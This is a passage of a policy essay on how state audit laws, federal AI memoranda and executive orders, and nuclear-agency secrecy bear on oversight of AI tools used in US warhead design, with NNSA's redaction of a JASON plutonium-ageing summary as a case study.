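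The developer's plan must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, and an independent review of those protections would help an official worried about tampering before delivery. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. However, those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and this law does not require the developer to tell its customers about the incidents. A laboratory that wants such warnings should ask for them in its licence.

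Retention periods differ even more than access does. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is on the market, plus five years. If a model is on the market for two years, the developer could discard the report after seven, when a warhead part approved with the model's help may have decades of service left. The laboratory should get a copy before the retention period ends.

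California is regulating the auditors themselves. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes an act that the state enacted on 9 September. It requires a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which auditors must register before selling the audits the act covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted ban covers only the period of the audit. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a bill on 9 September that sets out how outside organizations can check AI systems against state law.

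The accord is weaker than either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they do, two evaluators could test very different things and both conclude that a company's controls work. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI, whose model runs on Venado, signed the accord, but its evaluator will presumably examine the commercial service, while the laboratories use a specially configured copy.

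### Which federal rules reach a classified tool

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 required civilian agencies to test any "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it fell short. The duty to stop goes further than any of the audits above. But the memorandum doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes any computer system protected under the rules for classified defence information. Venado, on its classified network, is such a system. Sandia's chatbot for sensitive unclassified questions probably isn't, so the civilian rules would apply to it.

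The exemption depends on which computer runs the tool, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. If the bracket team moved its surrogate from an unclassified machine to a classified one, the general AI rules would no longer apply, even though the bracket would be just as likely to break.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum (NSPM-11) that sets AI policy for national security agencies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the attached guidance, which had included minimum testing steps for high-impact uses. One of the new policy's four aims is assurance, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorized interference. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes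 the new memorandum as speeding up adoption and revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

"Reliable" is a fair goal, but it sets no accuracy target for a surrogate. The working rules for accuracy are still older ones, such as the quality-assurance order, Sandia's maturity scale and the yearly assessment, which predate the memorandum and don't depend on it.

Another provision is relevant to the withdrawn model. Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, reports that companies must get approval before they switch off, weaken or alter an AI system on which US forces rely. It is unclear whether a design tool at Los Alamos counts as such a system. A vendor can't reach a model on an isolated network anyway, and it is not obvious that letting a licence lapse counts as disabling the model.

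Two executive orders from 2026 may also matter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, gave the committee that sets security rules for national security systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems. It addresses attacks rather than wrong answers from AI tools. The second order, signed on 29 September, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A definition drafted with frontier models in mind could easily leave out a small surrogate model that predicts stress, even though an error in the surrogate might do more harm.

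Some specialists want rules written specifically for AI in nuclear work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research that February. One finding was that testing lags behind the development of new uses, and one option was a dedicated testing and assurance regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, including isolated ones. The participants worried most about AI in decisions on launching weapons and considered research and development less risky. That order is surely right, because a flawed launch warning might leave only minutes to catch the error, while a design error has to get past load tests, red teams and years of surveillance. But less urgent risks also get less attention, and an undetected design error could be in every copy of a warhead.

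### The secrecy objection

The yearly reports go to the President and Congress only in classified form, so the public can't learn from them whether AI influenced the judgement of a warhead, whether a red team objected or what happened next. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Project Genesis at LLNL* calls AI work at Livermore "the Next Oversight Gap". Critics argue that evidence outsiders can't examine gives them no more assurance than a promise, and that an agency that decides what to keep secret will be tempted to hide embarrassing information.

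The cores of US warheads, known as pits, contain plutonium that changes slowly with age, and NNSA often cites this ageing to justify an expensive programme to make new pits. Congress ordered JASON to study the question. JASON finished in March 2026 and wrote an unclassified summary, as it had for two earlier studies whose summaries became public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning research group, requested the new summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA sent it with the entire contents blacked out, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), published on 15 July. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the choice "calls into question whether the JASON's conclusions support NNSA's oft-stated urgency".

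NNSA released the summary 23 days later but still withholds the full report. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, quotes JASON's conclusion that the changes seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON also encouraged NNSA to keep building the capacity to make pits, in case ageing causes problems later. The summary was therefore both awkward and useful for NNSA, and the conclusions Liang reports reveal nothing about how a weapon works.

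This doesn't prove that NNSA meant to hide a finding. An unclassified document isn't automatically public, since the Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, including one for internal deliberations. A cautious official with a deadline might black out everything and leave a colleague to decide on appeal what to release. But, as critics point out, an outsider would see the same black page in either case.

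AI makes the objection somewhat stronger. Outside scientists can study plutonium ageing in the open literature, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published its own analysis in 2025. Outsiders cannot do the same for a model trained on Restricted Data. If a review found that such a model often misled designers, the public would depend entirely on what NNSA chose to release.

Defenders of the system reply that although the public can't see the data, cleared reviewers see more than any commercial auditor does. A dual validation team can work through every underground test on record and run its own experiments, whereas an Illinois auditor may have to leave the building without notes and then publish a report with passages removed. Review of commercial AI can also be confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*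 (2026) complained to the President that the government's new scheme for reviewing frontier models was confidential.

A red team from two rival laboratories is competent to review the physics, and is a far more demanding reviewer than an auditor who checks that a company followed its own plan. Its independence is less certain, because most people qualified to review a weapons calculation work for one of the three laboratories, all funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). JASON is the main exception, but the plutonium summary showed how much control NNSA has over what the public learns from JASON's work.

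Parts of the gap could close without revealing weapon data. NNSA could publish how many AI-assisted results entered a yearly assessment, how many reviewers rejected, and what share of planted errors the reviewers caught. It could also adopt a rule from Illinois, where a developer that removes a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. When Congress commissions a study, it could set the release date of an unclassified summary in the same law, so that the decision to publish is made before anyone has read the findings.
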